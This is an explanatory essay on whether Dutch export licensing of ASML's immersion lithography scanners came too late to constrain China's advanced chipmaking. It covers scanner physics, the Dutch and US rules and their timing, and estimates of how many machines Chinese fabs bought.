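# Whether Dutch lithography licensing came too late to constrain China's advanced chipmaking

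## Lithography machines, chip generations and export licences

Since 2019 the Netherlands has blocked exports to China of the most advanced chip-printing machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. It phased in export licensing for the next most advanced class in 2023 and 2024, and Chinese chipmakers bought large numbers of those machines in the meantime. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argue in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that these purchases are letting China make near-frontier chips in growing quantity. Others respond that China still cannot make such chips cheaply or in large numbers without the most advanced machines. Fedasiuk and Torres also consider the 2019 embargo a success.

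According to the American Enterprise Institute, ASML also ships about 90 per cent of the next best class of machine. Foundries are companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs. The largest is TSMC, in Taiwan, whose processes are the benchmark for the rest of the industry. SMIC is the largest foundry in mainland China. Its main customer is Huawei, a Chinese electronics company that designs phone processors and AI chips. American sanctions have cut Huawei off from TSMC.

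### How a scanner prints a chip

A chip is a stack of patterned layers built on a disc of silicon called a wafer. A lithography scanner prints the patterns, and ASML's *Lithography principles* describes it as essentially a projector. Light passes through a mask that carries the pattern for one layer, and optics shrink the image and project it onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The scanner then moves the wafer slightly and prints the next copy, until copies cover the disc. Other machines etch the pattern in, and the wafer returns to the scanner for its next layer. A modern 7nm logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps.

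How fine a pattern the scanner can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

resolution = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Resolution here is the smallest feature the machine can print, which in a pattern of evenly spaced lines is the width of one line or gap. The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, such as the mask, the angle of the light and the chemistry of the coating. Engineers can lower k1 with effort, but ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA* gives 0.25 as the physical limit.

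Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) scanners use light of 193 nm and hold a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer. The water allows a larger aperture. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* gives 1.35, against about 0.93 for a dry machine at the same wavelength. An anonymous chip-industry veteran who writes as Lithos Graphien, in *Litho World & Commerce* (2023), puts the lowest usable k1 at 0.27, so the sum is:

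0.27 × 193 / 1.35 = 38.6 nm

ASML quotes a resolution of 38 nm for these machines. Even at the physical limit of 0.25, it would be 35.7 nm, so a single exposure could print only slightly finer features.

EUV (extreme ultraviolet) scanners, the class that China has never received, use light of 13.5 nm. Almost every material absorbs light of that wavelength, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and with mirrors in place of lenses, and its aperture is only 0.33. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* nonetheless gives a resolution of 13 nm, which implies a k1 of about 0.32:

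0.32 × 13.5 / 0.33 = 13.1 nm

An EUV scanner therefore prints features about a third the size while operating further from the physical limit, which gives the chipmaker more room for error.

Chipmakers can get below 38 nm without EUV by printing one layer in several exposures, which is called multi-patterning. If a layer needs parallel lines with centres 40 nm apart, the lines and gaps are each 20 nm wide, about half of what an immersion scanner can resolve. Engineers therefore put every other line on one mask and the remaining lines on a second. The centres on each mask are then 80 nm apart, which requires a resolution of 40 nm, and the scanner can just achieve that. The second exposure, shifted by 40 nm, places its lines in the spaces left by the first, and trimming brings each line down to its final width. In "self-aligned" versions, films deposited along the edges of a coarse pattern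 replace some of the exposures.

All this takes more scanner time, since every exposure is another pass through the machine, and each pass can introduce defects. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese fabs (chip factories) need one and a half to two times as many immersion scanner hours per wafer as TSMC needs with EUV.

The second exposure must also line up with the first. Overlay is the alignment error between two printed patterns, measured in nanometres. In the example above, an error of 2.5 nm would narrow the gap on one side of a line from 20 nm to 17.5 nm and widen the gap on the other side to 22.5 nm. A single exposure avoids this error between neighbouring lines because the mask fixes the distance between them. Overlay therefore matters much more to a chipmaker without EUV.

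ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* lists an overlay of 2.5 nm for a recent version of the NXT:1980i, the immersion scanner at the centre of the dispute. That figure is for matched machines, where a wafer may be exposed on one scanner and then on another. Using the same scanner for both exposures roughly halves the overlay error, according to Graphien. Fabs normally avoid this because a stopped machine then delays every wafer that depends on it.

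### Node names, yield and wafer starts

The industry sorts chips into generations, or nodes, and names each after a length, but the names are only labels. A node's minimum metal pitch is the distance between the centres of neighbouring wires where they are closest. *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, which the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published in early 2023, lists this pitch for TSMC's 16, 7 and 5 nm nodes, and none of the listed values is 16, 7 or 5 nm. Half the pitch is the resolution needed to print the layer, and the formula uses it to give the smallest number of immersion exposures that could do so.

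| TSMC node | Minimum metal pitch | Resolution needed | Fewest immersion exposures, on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16nm | 64 nm | 32 nm | 2 |
| 7nm | 40 nm | 20 nm | 2 |
| 5nm | 28 nm | 14 nm | 3 |

An EUV scanner could in theory print any of the three in one exposure, though only barely at 5nm. The last column is also optimistic because it is based on straight, even lines and a process at the limit of the optics, while real layers have line ends, corners and breaks. According to Graphien, the most critical layers at 7nm actually take three to four passes. TSMC made its first 7nm chips this way, using only immersion scanners, before it adopted EUV.

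Names like "7nm" are labels, so one company's "7nm" need not match another's. "7nm-class" means a process comparable to the one TSMC first sold as "7nm", regardless of who runs it or which machines they use.

A fab that can make an advanced chip may still be unable to make it in large numbers. Its output depends on its capacity and its yield. Capacity is measured in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers that enter production each month. Yield is the share of the chips on a wafer that work. A fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month, with 60 large chips on each, makes 300,000 working chips a month at a yield of 50 per cent, but only 120,000 at 20 per cent.

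The number of wafer starts a set of scanners can support depends on how many times each wafer must pass through them. At 275 wafers an hour, around the clock, one machine could make about 2.4 million passes a year. If each wafer needed 40 immersion passes, a round number chosen for illustration, the machine could support at most 60,000 wafers a year, or 5,000 wafer starts a month. If multi-patterning raised the number to 60 passes, the maximum would fall to about 3,300 wafer starts a month. No fab runs its scanners without a pause, so the real figures would be lower.

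### Licence, denial and ban

The Dutch order of June 2023, published in the government gazette Staatscourant as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), forbids anyone to export the listed equipment without a licence from the trade minister. The applicant has to name the destination, the recipient and the end user, and customs may ask for the sales contract and a statement of end use. The minister can attach conditions to a licence, and she can withdraw it later if the exporter supplied false information or broke the conditions, or for reasons of foreign and security policy. According to the explanatory notes, Dutch law has separate powers to prohibit an export and to require a licence for it, and the minister used the licensing power.

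The Dutch foreign ministry said explicitly that its measure was not an export ban and that the cabinet would decide on each application, the IT magazine Computable reported. A denial therefore blocks only one application, whereas a ban would rule out applications altogether. In the first months, the government granted a few licences for advanced chipmaking equipment to China, according to *Vragen van het lid Zeedijk* (2024), trade minister Geoffrey van Leeuwen's February 2024 answers to the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer. In each case it had weighed the product, its possible uses, the end user and the country. Van Leeuwen added that one licence can cover several shipments, so the number of licences does not give the number of machines.

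The Dutch government can also revoke a licence after granting it. A month earlier, ASML had announced in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the government had partly revoked a licence for two of the company's newer immersion scanners, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. The decision affected a small number of Chinese customers.

A licence requirement can amount to a ban, as it has for EUV sales to China. ASML needs a licence to export EUV machines, as it does for its other controlled sales, but Verdict's *Export control over ASML tools to return to Dutch government* notes that the Dutch government has never allowed it to ship one to a Chinese customer. Many writers call this a ban, and the effect on the buyer is the same, but the government can start or stop approving sales without changing the law. American officials also use a middle form, the presumption of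 denial, under which they expect to refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a reason not to.

The Dutch order requires a licence for a scanner that uses light of 193 nm or longer if its resolution is 45 nm or finer and its overlay is 1.50 nm or less. The order calculates resolution with k1 fixed at 0.25, so an immersion scanner with an aperture of 1.35 meets the resolution condition at about 36 nm, while a dry scanner with an aperture of 0.93 misses it at about 52 nm. The overlay condition covered the NXT:2000i and later immersion models but initially excluded the NXT:1980i. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) records that the Dutch government extended the requirement to the NXT:1980i in September 2024.

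The choice of k1 can decide whether a rule has any effect. The American rule of October 2022 had the same limit of 45 nm but set k1 at 0.35. According to Graphien, this gave immersion scanners a nominal resolution of 50 nm, so the rule covered none of them. Graphien also claims that the Dutch resolution limit covered every immersion scanner on paper and that the Dutch did not enforce it. The wording of the order does not support this, because a scanner has to meet both the resolution and overlay conditions, and the NXT:1980i did not meet the overlay condition.

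The list now in force, in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), covers scanners with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm; more precise scanners have moved to a common EU list. The 2.5 nm overlay in ASML's description of the NXT:1980Fi does not show that the machine falls outside the list. The legal limit applies to overlay between two exposures on the same scanner, while ASML's figure is for matched scanners, where the error is larger.

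Controls also differ in which buyers they cover. A country-wide control requires a licence for every buyer in a country. The Dutch rule covers every buyer in China, although it does not single China out. *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023) calls the rule country-neutral, and it applies to every destination outside the EU. A fab-specific control requires a licence only for named companies or for plants that make advanced chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, has a rule of this type, which applies when the exporter knows that the goods will go to a facility producing advanced chips. When the United States extended its controls to more immersion scanners in October 2023, the restrictions applied, in ASML's words, to "a limited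 number of advanced production facilities", so the same scanner could still go to a Chinese plant that made older chips.

Fab-specific controls are attractive because most of the world's chips are not advanced, and the trade in machines to make them can continue. But the same scanner can be used in either kind of plant, so the seller has to know what the buyer will do with it, and an unlisted company can buy what a listed one cannot. A list also binds only the sellers whom the listing government can reach. *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that toolmakers outside the United States sold far more to Chinese firms under American restrictions than US toolmakers did. A country-wide licence requirement avoids these problems in principle, but its strictness depends on the officials who decide the applications. A government that requires a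 licence for every buyer and grants most applications may let through more machines than one that refuses all sales to a dozen plants.

The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would leave officials much less discretion. It would ban sales to China of chipmaking tools with few other suppliers, including immersion scanners, and stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold there. Allies would have to align their own rules or face American restrictions. On 26 November 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do business in China (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). ASML expects about a fifth of this year's sales to come from China. The bill's backers want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress is due to take up in December, and the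 Dutch cabinet is preparing in case the MATCH Act passes.

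## What "too late" means and which dates it is measured from

The charge that the Dutch acted too late has also come from inside the Dutch government. In November 2023 Dilan Yesilgöz, then justice minister and the front-runner in that month's election, told Bloomberg that the Netherlands should have cooperated with the United States sooner. When her interviewers raised the coming restrictions on ASML, she said "it was probably better if we had taken them before." Her remark is weaker than the headline Air Freight News gave its reprint of the interview, *ASML China export curbs came too late, Dutch PM frontrunner says*. She did not claim that an earlier rule would have kept SMIC from making the Huawei phone processor that had unnerved American officials that summer. She was also talking about the restrictions on ASML's newest immersion scanners; the NXT:1980i stayed outside Dutch licensing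 for another ten months.

That autumn, Graphien objected that the controls did not block 7nm production at all as long as Chinese fabs could buy the NXT:1980i. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute expanded on this argument in April 2026, saying that Chinese chipmakers had two years to stockpile equipment before the Dutch rules tightened, and that China's scanners can now print millions of high-end chips a year.

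Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Immersion scanners good enough for advanced chips stayed on sale to Chinese fabs after October 2022.
2. Chinese fabs bought many more of them as a result.
3. Those scanners can make advanced chips.
4. China's output of advanced chips depends on them.
5. An earlier or wider rule would have prevented that output.

Someone could accept the first four and still reject the fifth. Chinese fabs already owned immersion scanners in October 2022, and according to Fedasiuk and Torres, SMIC made and sold 7nm chips that year. If the older machines were enough for SMIC's advanced lines, the later purchases added capacity but no new ability. Buyers who know a rule is coming also order before it starts, so an earlier rule with the same warning time might only have made the rush happen earlier.

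### What the controls could have prevented

Whether the controls came too late depends on what they were supposed to stop. If the aim was to keep China from making any 7nm-class chip, the Dutch rules of 2023 and 2024 were too late, because SMIC was already selling such chips in 2022. To prevent that, the Netherlands would have had to withhold immersion scanners years earlier, but in 2019 American officials were asking it to stop EUV sales instead. According to Graphien, they assumed that a chipmaker needed EUV to make 7nm chips at production scale.

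Large volume is a separate and vaguer aim. The research firm Rhodium Group points out in *All In*, its analysis of the October 2023 American rules, that TSMC's early 7nm processes used no EUV and that Apple sold more than 116 million phones with processors from those lines in 2019 alone. Immersion scanners can therefore support a very large output of phone chips, given enough machines and a good process. AI chips are harder to produce in volume because they are bigger. Rhodium compares two chips TSMC made on 7nm lines, a phone processor of about 98 square millimetres and an Nvidia AI chip of 826. About 600 of the phone processors fit on a wafer, but only 66 of the AI chips. If 20 defects land on the wafer and each ruins a different chip, 580 phone processors still work, a yield of 97 per cent, but only 46 AI chips do, a yield of 70 per cent.

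The gap in yield between the two chips widens as defects increase. If the extra passes of multi-patterning doubled the defects to 40, and these landed at random so that some chips had more than one, the expected yield would be (1 − 1/600)^40, or about 94 per cent, for the phone processor and (1 − 1/66)^40, or about 54 per cent, for the AI chip. A control that raises the number of defects may thus reduce Huawei's output of AI chips considerably while having little effect on its phones, so whether it prevented production in "large volume" depends on which chip is meant.

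A third possible aim is to stop China's progress to 5nm and beyond, which is closest to the purpose of the 2023 Dutch order. The order covered systems capable of making chips at 5nm or finer, according to Che's South China Morning Post article *Chinese chip makers can import critical ASML tools until 2024*. The Americans set their threshold for advanced logic chips at the much less advanced 16 and 14nm generations. Rhodium expected critics to call that threshold inevitably leaky, since a competent fab can reach 14nm and even 7nm without EUV. The two governments used the same measurements of the same machines but chose different goals. The Dutch order could therefore have achieved everything its drafters wanted without affecting SMIC's 7nm production.

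### Late, narrow or loosely applied

Critics often use "late" for three complaints. The first is that a government adopted the right rule after buyers already had what they needed. The second is that the rule left out an important machine or buyer, which would make it too narrow whenever it took effect. The third is that the rule covered the machine but the government licensed the sale anyway.

The distinction matters most for the NXT:1980i, which the Dutch brought under licence in September 2024. The order of June 2023 had exempted this scanner because its overlay was too coarse to meet the legal test. If the minister had issued the same order a year earlier, Chinese fabs could still have bought every NXT:1980i they wanted. The problem was the order's scope, so an earlier date would have helped only if the order had also covered this scanner.

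The order had the right scope for the NXT:2000i and later models, and the complaint is partly about its date and partly about the licences. Che reported that the Dutch government allowed ASML to keep shipping these scanners to China through the end of 2023, so Chinese foundries had four more months to import them after the rule took effect. Rhodium Group calls these months a grace period.

Fedasiuk and Torres complain of lateness, but their remedies are mostly about scope and strictness. They want controls based on what a scanner can do, a presumption of denial for all of China, and limits on servicing the machines already there. Writing in 2026, they could not propose an earlier date, but they still blame the "loophole" first on the controls the Biden administration enacted in 2022, before turning to the Dutch timetable.

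### From the EUV block to the NXT:1980i

The Dutch government blocked the export of EUV machines to China before ASML had delivered any. ASML obtained a licence in 2018 to sell one to a Chinese customer, according to ITPro's *Report claims US pressured Dutch government to scrap China trade deal*. The government did not renew the licence before it expired on 30 June 2019, and ASML had not yet shipped anything, according to IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*.

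*De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The most important machine in the world"), by Baazil and Koc (2025), two journalists who covered ASML for Bloomberg, describes a White House meeting on 18 July 2019. American officials told the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, that the machine SMIC had ordered must not reach China under any circumstances. They said that if the Dutch allowed the export, the United States would stop EUV production by withholding American parts, including the laser that the ASML subsidiary Cymer makes in San Diego. Rutte promised to consider the decision carefully.

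With immersion scanners the governments started from a worse position, because Chinese fabs already had them. The main steps, with the distance of each from the first broad American rule, were:

| Date | Step | Effect on Chinese buyers of scanners | Days from 7 October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2019 | ASML's Dutch licence to sell EUV to China lapses | No EUV machines | 1,195 before |
| 7 October 2022 | First broad US rule on chipmaking equipment | ASML's immersion scanners stay on sale | 0 |
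| January 2023 | Informal understanding between the US, the Netherlands and Japan | No change in law | about 100 |
| 1 September 2023 | Dutch order takes effect | NXT:2000i and later need a licence; ASML may ship under licence until the end of the year | 329 |
| 17 October 2023 | US publishes wider rules | Advanced fabs lose access to more immersion scanners, including the NXT:1980i | 375 |
| 1 January 2024 | Licensed shipments of NXT:2000i and later end; ASML announces the partial revocation of a licence | A small number of customers lose deliveries planned for 2023 | 451 |
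| 7 September 2024 | Dutch licensing extends to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Every buyer in China needs a licence for them | 701 |

Fedasiuk and Torres's "two-year window" matches the 701 days at the bottom of the table, so it fits only the older models. For the newer models, the window lasted 451 days, about fifteen months, and ASML needed Dutch permission to ship them during the last four months. Measured from the January 2023 understanding, when the Dutch first committed themselves, the delay was about seven months for the newer models and twenty for the older ones.

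The partial revocation barely changes these numbers, because it applied to a licence for 2023 shipments and ASML announced it on 1 January 2024, when permission to ship the newer scanners was ending anyway.

### Whether the Dutch lagged behind Washington

The United States did not block exports of immersion scanners to China on 7 October 2022, so counting from that date wrongly suggests that the Netherlands still allowed exports the Americans had stopped. This is partly because the American rule used a k1 of 0.35, which by Graphien's reading kept the scanners outside its 45 nm limit. A k1 of 0.31 would have caught them. With 0.35, a scanner using the same light would have needed a numerical aperture of just over 1.50 to be caught, and ASML's have 1.35.

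The 0.35 is probably an older definition that the drafters left in place, although Graphien treats it as a mistake that the Commerce Department made in October 2022. The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) lists three changes for chipmaking equipment: a new entry on the control list, a licence requirement for goods going to advanced Chinese fabs, and limits on what Americans may do for those fabs. It does not list a new definition of scanner resolution. The new list entry, 3B090, covers machines that deposit thin films on a wafer, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022). Whichever explanation of the 0.35 is right, the October 2022 rule did not put ASML's immersion scanners on the American list.

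The rest of the rule affected ASML only marginally. The licence requirement for advanced fabs carried a presumption of denial, but it covered only goods under American export law, which did not apply to a scanner built in the Netherlands with a small enough share of American content. The limits on Americans went further. A US citizen working for ASML now needed a licence to help ship or service a scanner for an advanced Chinese fab, even if the scanner was outside American jurisdiction, though a Dutch colleague doing the same job did not.

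American officials closed the gap for scanners a year later, with the rules of 17 October 2023. These used a k1 of 0.25, as the Dutch rules already did, and raised the overlay limit from the Dutch 1.50 nm to 2.40 nm. This extended the controls to the NXT:1980i and, according to Rhodium Group, the older NXT:1970i. The rules also set the minimum American content for such scanners at zero, so the United States claimed authority over a Dutch machine even if it contained nothing American, unless the exporting country had equivalent controls.

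The Netherlands required licences for the NXT:2000i and later models 46 days before the United States published its own requirement. It did not require them for the NXT:1980i until 326 days after the American publication, although the Dutch requirement then covered every buyer in China and the American one only advanced fabs. The delay on the NXT:1980i is the harder one to defend, because the American rule had already specified the performance range that the Dutch government had left out. In a parliamentary debate a week after the American announcement, trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher said that the cabinet did not oppose the new rules but wanted a more European approach, according to Reuters' *Dutch lawmakers question new US export restrictions on ASML chip machine* (2023).

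The critics' starting date still has some merit. From October 2022, American toolmakers needed licences to supply advanced Chinese fabs, and their government expected to refuse them. ASML could sell immersion scanners to the same fabs without a licence for almost another eleven months. The Dutch were therefore behind the United States in restricting their companies' sales. But the United States had not already stopped sales of these scanners, so the Dutch did not undo its work.

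So the first premise holds, with some limits. Until 1 September 2023 any Chinese fab could buy any immersion scanner without a Dutch licence, and until the end of that year ASML could still deliver the newest models under licence. Advanced fabs could buy the NXT:1980i until the American rules of October 2023, and all other Chinese plants could buy it without a Dutch licence until September 2024. The wider trade has also continued. Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) reported that in April 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, told Secretary of State Marco Rubio that ASML planned to begin shipping some of its deep ultraviolet machines to China as soon as the autumn.

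### The secret agreement of 2023

Besides the law, the two governments had a private arrangement in 2023 for the months before the Dutch rules took full effect. ASML was to give priority to customers outside China when it delivered immersion scanners. American officials expected this to hold down shipments to China until the restrictions began. Bloomberg revealed the arrangement in January 2024, and The Japan Times (2024) and the shipping journal AJOT also carried the story.

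On this account, the arrangement to serve other markets first failed because the chip industry was in a slump and there were too few customers outside China. ASML lobbied the Dutch government for licences to sell to China instead and received them, and China became its largest market that year. Bloomberg's sources said that ASML had not violated the letter of the agreement. The Americans responded with the October 2023 rules, and late that year they asked ASML to halt some scheduled shipments immediately.

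Baazil and Koc tell the story differently in their book, whose chapter on the affair has "a broken gentlemen's agreement" in its title. The fullest English account of their version is third-hand, in 3DTested's *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*, which retells an NL Times report on the book. In this version, the deal was stricter, and ASML was to deliver only the limited number of machines it already owed under contract and then stop. Its chief executive, Peter Wennink, sold more. Rutte told him that the company was entering dangerous territory, and the Dutch government felt misled and humiliated. ASML's *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) calls the book's statements highly inaccurate and denies that the company consciously broke any agreement with any government.

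The two versions differ on the deal's terms as well as on ASML's conduct. Extra sales to China would break a promise to deliver only what was under contract, but not a promise to put other customers first, as long as those customers got their machines. No government has published the deal's text, and neither Bloomberg nor 3DTested reports how many machines it allowed.

The accounts are also not independent of each other, since the book draws on Baazil and Koc's work for Bloomberg. They say they spoke to more than a hundred people on background and never relied on one side alone for an important revelation. Sanne van der Lugt, a China specialist at the Leiden Asia Center, doubts the story. In *ASML deserved better* (van der Lugt, 2025), she calls it thinly sourced and writes that Koc once told her in private that the US government had deliberately leaked him the information behind some of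 his ASML articles. Such a leak could still be accurate, but American officials had a reason to blame ASML because their stopgap had failed.

Bloomberg's version fits the licensing record better for the last months of the year. From 1 September ASML needed, and had, the trade minister's permission to send an NXT:2000i or any later model to China. Ministers may have misjudged how many machines the licences would allow, since one licence can cover several shipments. Before September, ASML needed no licence for any immersion scanner, so the informal promise was the only limit, and the Dutch government could not legally enforce it.

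## How many immersion scanners Chinese fabs bought, and when

By number of machines, Chinese fabs bought 26 per cent of the immersion scanners ASML sold in 2022, 45 per cent in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024. These figures come from an eleven-month investigation of the five leading makers of chipmaking equipment by the House Select Committee on the CCP. ASML cooperated and gave the committee sales data.

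Multiplying these shares by ASML's worldwide sales gives the number of machines that went to China. ASML sold about 81 immersion scanners in 2022 and about 125 in 2023. The American Enterprise Institute puts 2024 sales at 129 and estimates that close to 90 of those scanners went to China.

| Year | Immersion scanners sold worldwide | China's share | Sold to China | Sold elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
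| 2022 | about 81 | 26% | about 21 | about 60 |
| 2023 | about 125 | 45% | about 56 | about 69 |
| 2024 | 129 | 70% | about 90 | about 39 |

China's purchases roughly quadrupled in two years. They grew by about 60 per cent in 2024, and China's share jumped from 45 to 70 per cent partly because customers elsewhere bought far fewer machines that year.

The committee's other shares provide a rough check. It found that China bought 52 per cent of dry scanners, the older machines without the layer of water, in 2023 and 64 per cent in 2024. *Financial performance*, a chapter of ASML's 2024 annual report, gives sales of 374 deep ultraviolet machines for 2024. Subtracting the immersion scanners leaves 245 dry ones, of which China bought about 157. Adding China's 90 immersion scanners makes 247, or 59 per cent of the 418 lithography machines of all kinds that ASML sold that year. This matches the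 committee's figure for all lithography, and the same calculation for 2023 also matches, at 44 per cent.

The table leaves out immersion scanners made by the Japanese company Nikon, ASML's only competitor for these machines, which has a small share of the market. It may include machines that went to foreign-owned plants in China, such as the large factory run by the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix, because the committee describes its revenue figures as sales to facilities based in China.

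### Sales in 2025 and 2026

China's share for 2025 is known by value, so the number of machines is less certain. China accounted for 33 per cent of ASML's system sales that year, down from 41 per cent in 2024, according to ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*. ASML's total system sales rose from €21.8 billion to €24.5 billion, so Chinese spending on new machines fell only from about €8.9 billion to about €8.1 billion.

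If Chinese fabs had cut every kind of purchase in proportion, they would have bought about 82 immersion scanners in 2025, but they may not have cut immersion scanners at all. ASML's *Financial performance* for 2025 shows that its worldwide sales of dry scanners fell by about €1.4 billion, while immersion sales rose by €0.6 billion. China had been buying 64 per cent of the dry scanners. If it also accounted for 64 per cent of the decline, its spending on them fell by about €0.9 billion, enough to explain the whole fall in its spending. A reasonable estimate is therefore 80 to 90 immersion scanners, though the true number could be outside that range if prices or the mix of models changed.

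ASML had expected a steeper fall, forecasting in spring 2025 that China would make up "a bit over 25%" of the year's system sales. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that China's share of sales reached 42 per cent in the third quarter, and ASML later told shareholders that its deep ultraviolet business in China was stronger than it had anticipated.

China's share of ASML's revenue has since nearly halved, mainly because customers elsewhere are buying more. In 2024 the share was 36 per cent, or about €10 billion. In October CFi.CN's *ASML 26Q3业绩爆表 光刻机供不应求扩产再提速* (2026) put ASML's forecast for its 2026 sales at €44 to €45 billion. The company expects a fifth of its sales to come from China, which would be about €9 billion. Chinese customers are therefore on course to spend only a little less than they did at the peak.

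These totals include servicing and dry scanners, so they do not give the number of immersion scanners for 2026, but they do suggest that sales have continued on a large scale. CFi.CN reported that ASML's revenue from mainland China more than doubled between the second and third quarters. It also reported that ASML sold 17 more immersion scanners worldwide than in the quarter before, with strong orders from the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects new Chinese fabs to support demand in 2027 and beyond.

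### The installed base

The American Enterprise Institute puts China's fleet at "several hundred" immersion scanners. By the estimates above, Chinese fabs bought about 250 from 2022 to 2025 and already had others, so that figure is plausible, but the institute doesn't break it down by model, owner or year of purchase. In its summary, the institute also applies "several hundred" to deep ultraviolet machines in general, which is much too low, since China bought nearly 250 lithography machines of all kinds in 2024 alone.

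The number of scanners in operation may be lower than the number sold, because sales totals include machines that are waiting for a cleanroom or held in reserve. A fab that expects to lose access to new machines has good reason to keep some in reserve.

### What the rules allowed at the time

The annual figures do not show in which months the scanners arrived. Spreading each year's sales evenly over its days gives a rough division between the periods of Dutch control:

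| Period | Dutch rule for China | Immersion scanners sold to China, rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 to August 2023 | No licence needed for any immersion model | 40 |
| September to December 2023 | Licence needed for the NXT:2000i and later | 20 |
| January to 6 September 2024 | Licensed shipments of the newer models over; NXT:1980i still free of licensing | 60 |
| 7 September 2024 to December 2025 | Licence needed for the NXT:1980i too | 110 to 120 |

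Sales were uneven. In December 2023 alone, China's imports of lithography equipment from the Netherlands rose by almost 1,000 per cent from a year earlier to $1.1 billion, according to the Bloomberg report in AJOT. The American Enterprise Institute values the 90 or so scanners of 2024 at $5 to $7 billion, or roughly $56 to $78 million each. At those prices, $1.1 billion would buy 14 to 20 immersion scanners, nearly as many as China bought in all of 2022. China spent some of the money on dry machines, so the real number was smaller. Even so, 20 scanners is probably too low for the last four months of 2023, and 40 too high for the period before.

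Which models Chinese fabs bought matters more than the months in which they bought them. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero. Almost all of the 90 or so scanners China bought in 2024 must therefore have been NXT:1980i machines. If deliveries followed orders, China bought a little over 30 NXT:1980i machines in 2023, and the other 25 or so immersion scanners it bought that year would have been newer models.

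On this estimate, Chinese fabs bought about 145 immersion scanners in 2023 and 2024, including about 120 of the NXT:1980i. The Dutch order of June 2023 exempted that machine, so starting the order in October 2022 would have required licences only for the 25 or so newer scanners bought in 2023 and a few more from late 2022. The complaint that the order came too late therefore applies to about a sixth of the purchases, and the complaint that it was too narrow applies to the rest.

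Even a sixth may overstate the possible effect of an earlier date. Fabs that lost access to the newer models in 2024 bought more of the older one, and they would probably have done the same a year earlier. They would then have had less precise scanners, which matters for multi-patterning, but perhaps just as many of them.

A critic could argue that licensing was extended to the NXT:1980i too late, but an earlier extension would not necessarily have stopped the sales. If the September 2024 rule had applied from October 2022, about 120 scanners that Chinese fabs bought in between would have needed a licence, apart from the newer ones that needed one anyway in late 2023. But the Dutch government could have granted those licences, and Chinese purchases in 2025, the first full year of licensing for the NXT:1980i, were about as high as in 2024. In October 2025, heise online's *Lithography systems*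 listed a version of the machine among those that ASML could still sell to China.

The Dutch government therefore seems to have approved most of the trade that it brought under licensing in 2024. More scanners probably reached China in the sixteen months after the extension than in the eleven months before September 2023, when ASML needed no licence for any of them. Licensing may still have changed where the machines went, which total sales would not show. But if the aim was to limit how many immersion scanners China has, the decisions on applications since September 2024 have mattered at least as much as the date of the rule.

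### Stockpiling or old orders

The surge in imports in December 2023 supports Fedasiuk and Torres's charge of stockpiling, since it came in the last month in which ASML could ship its newer scanners under licence. The increase of almost 1,000 per cent, to $1.1 billion, implies a low base of about $100 million a year earlier, the price of one or two immersion scanners. But a year of imports at the December rate would have exceeded the nearly $12 billion, including servicing income, that ASML earned from China in 2024, according to the American Enterprise Institute.

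Dry scanners are a useful comparison because the dispute over the Dutch rules was about immersion machines. China's share of ASML's dry sales also rose, from 36 per cent in 2022 to 64 per cent in 2024. Chinese companies were evidently building many fabs and buying equipment of every kind. But between 2023 and 2024 their purchases of dry scanners grew by only about 11 per cent, from 141 to 157, while their immersion purchases grew by about 60 per cent. The building boom cannot easily explain that difference, but fear of losing access could, as could a shift towards fabs that need more immersion scanners.

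Some of the toolmakers gave the House Select Committee on the CCP another explanation. They said they had more orders than they could fill in 2021 and 2022, and when customers outside China cut their investment in 2023, they made up for the lost revenue by shipping backlogged Chinese orders. The committee does not name the companies, but their account fits Bloomberg's report that ASML lobbied for licences that year.

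This explanation partly fits ASML's immersion scanner sales in 2023. The company sold about 44 more than in 2022, and about 35 of the additional machines went to China, as one would expect if ASML had finally caught up with a long queue that included Chinese buyers. But customers outside China also bought slightly more immersion scanners than in 2022. China therefore did not simply take machines that others had stopped buying, although demand elsewhere may have fallen short of what ASML had planned for.

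By contrast, China's share of revenue fell at two American toolmakers during the same slump. AJOT reported that it fell to 27 per cent at Applied Materials, the largest American maker of chip equipment, in the company's 2023 financial year, the second annual decline in a row. At Lam Research, it dropped from a peak of over 35 per cent to about a quarter. Weak demand elsewhere gave every toolmaker a reason to sell more to China, but ASML was freer to do so than the two American companies, which were bound by the American controls of October 2022.

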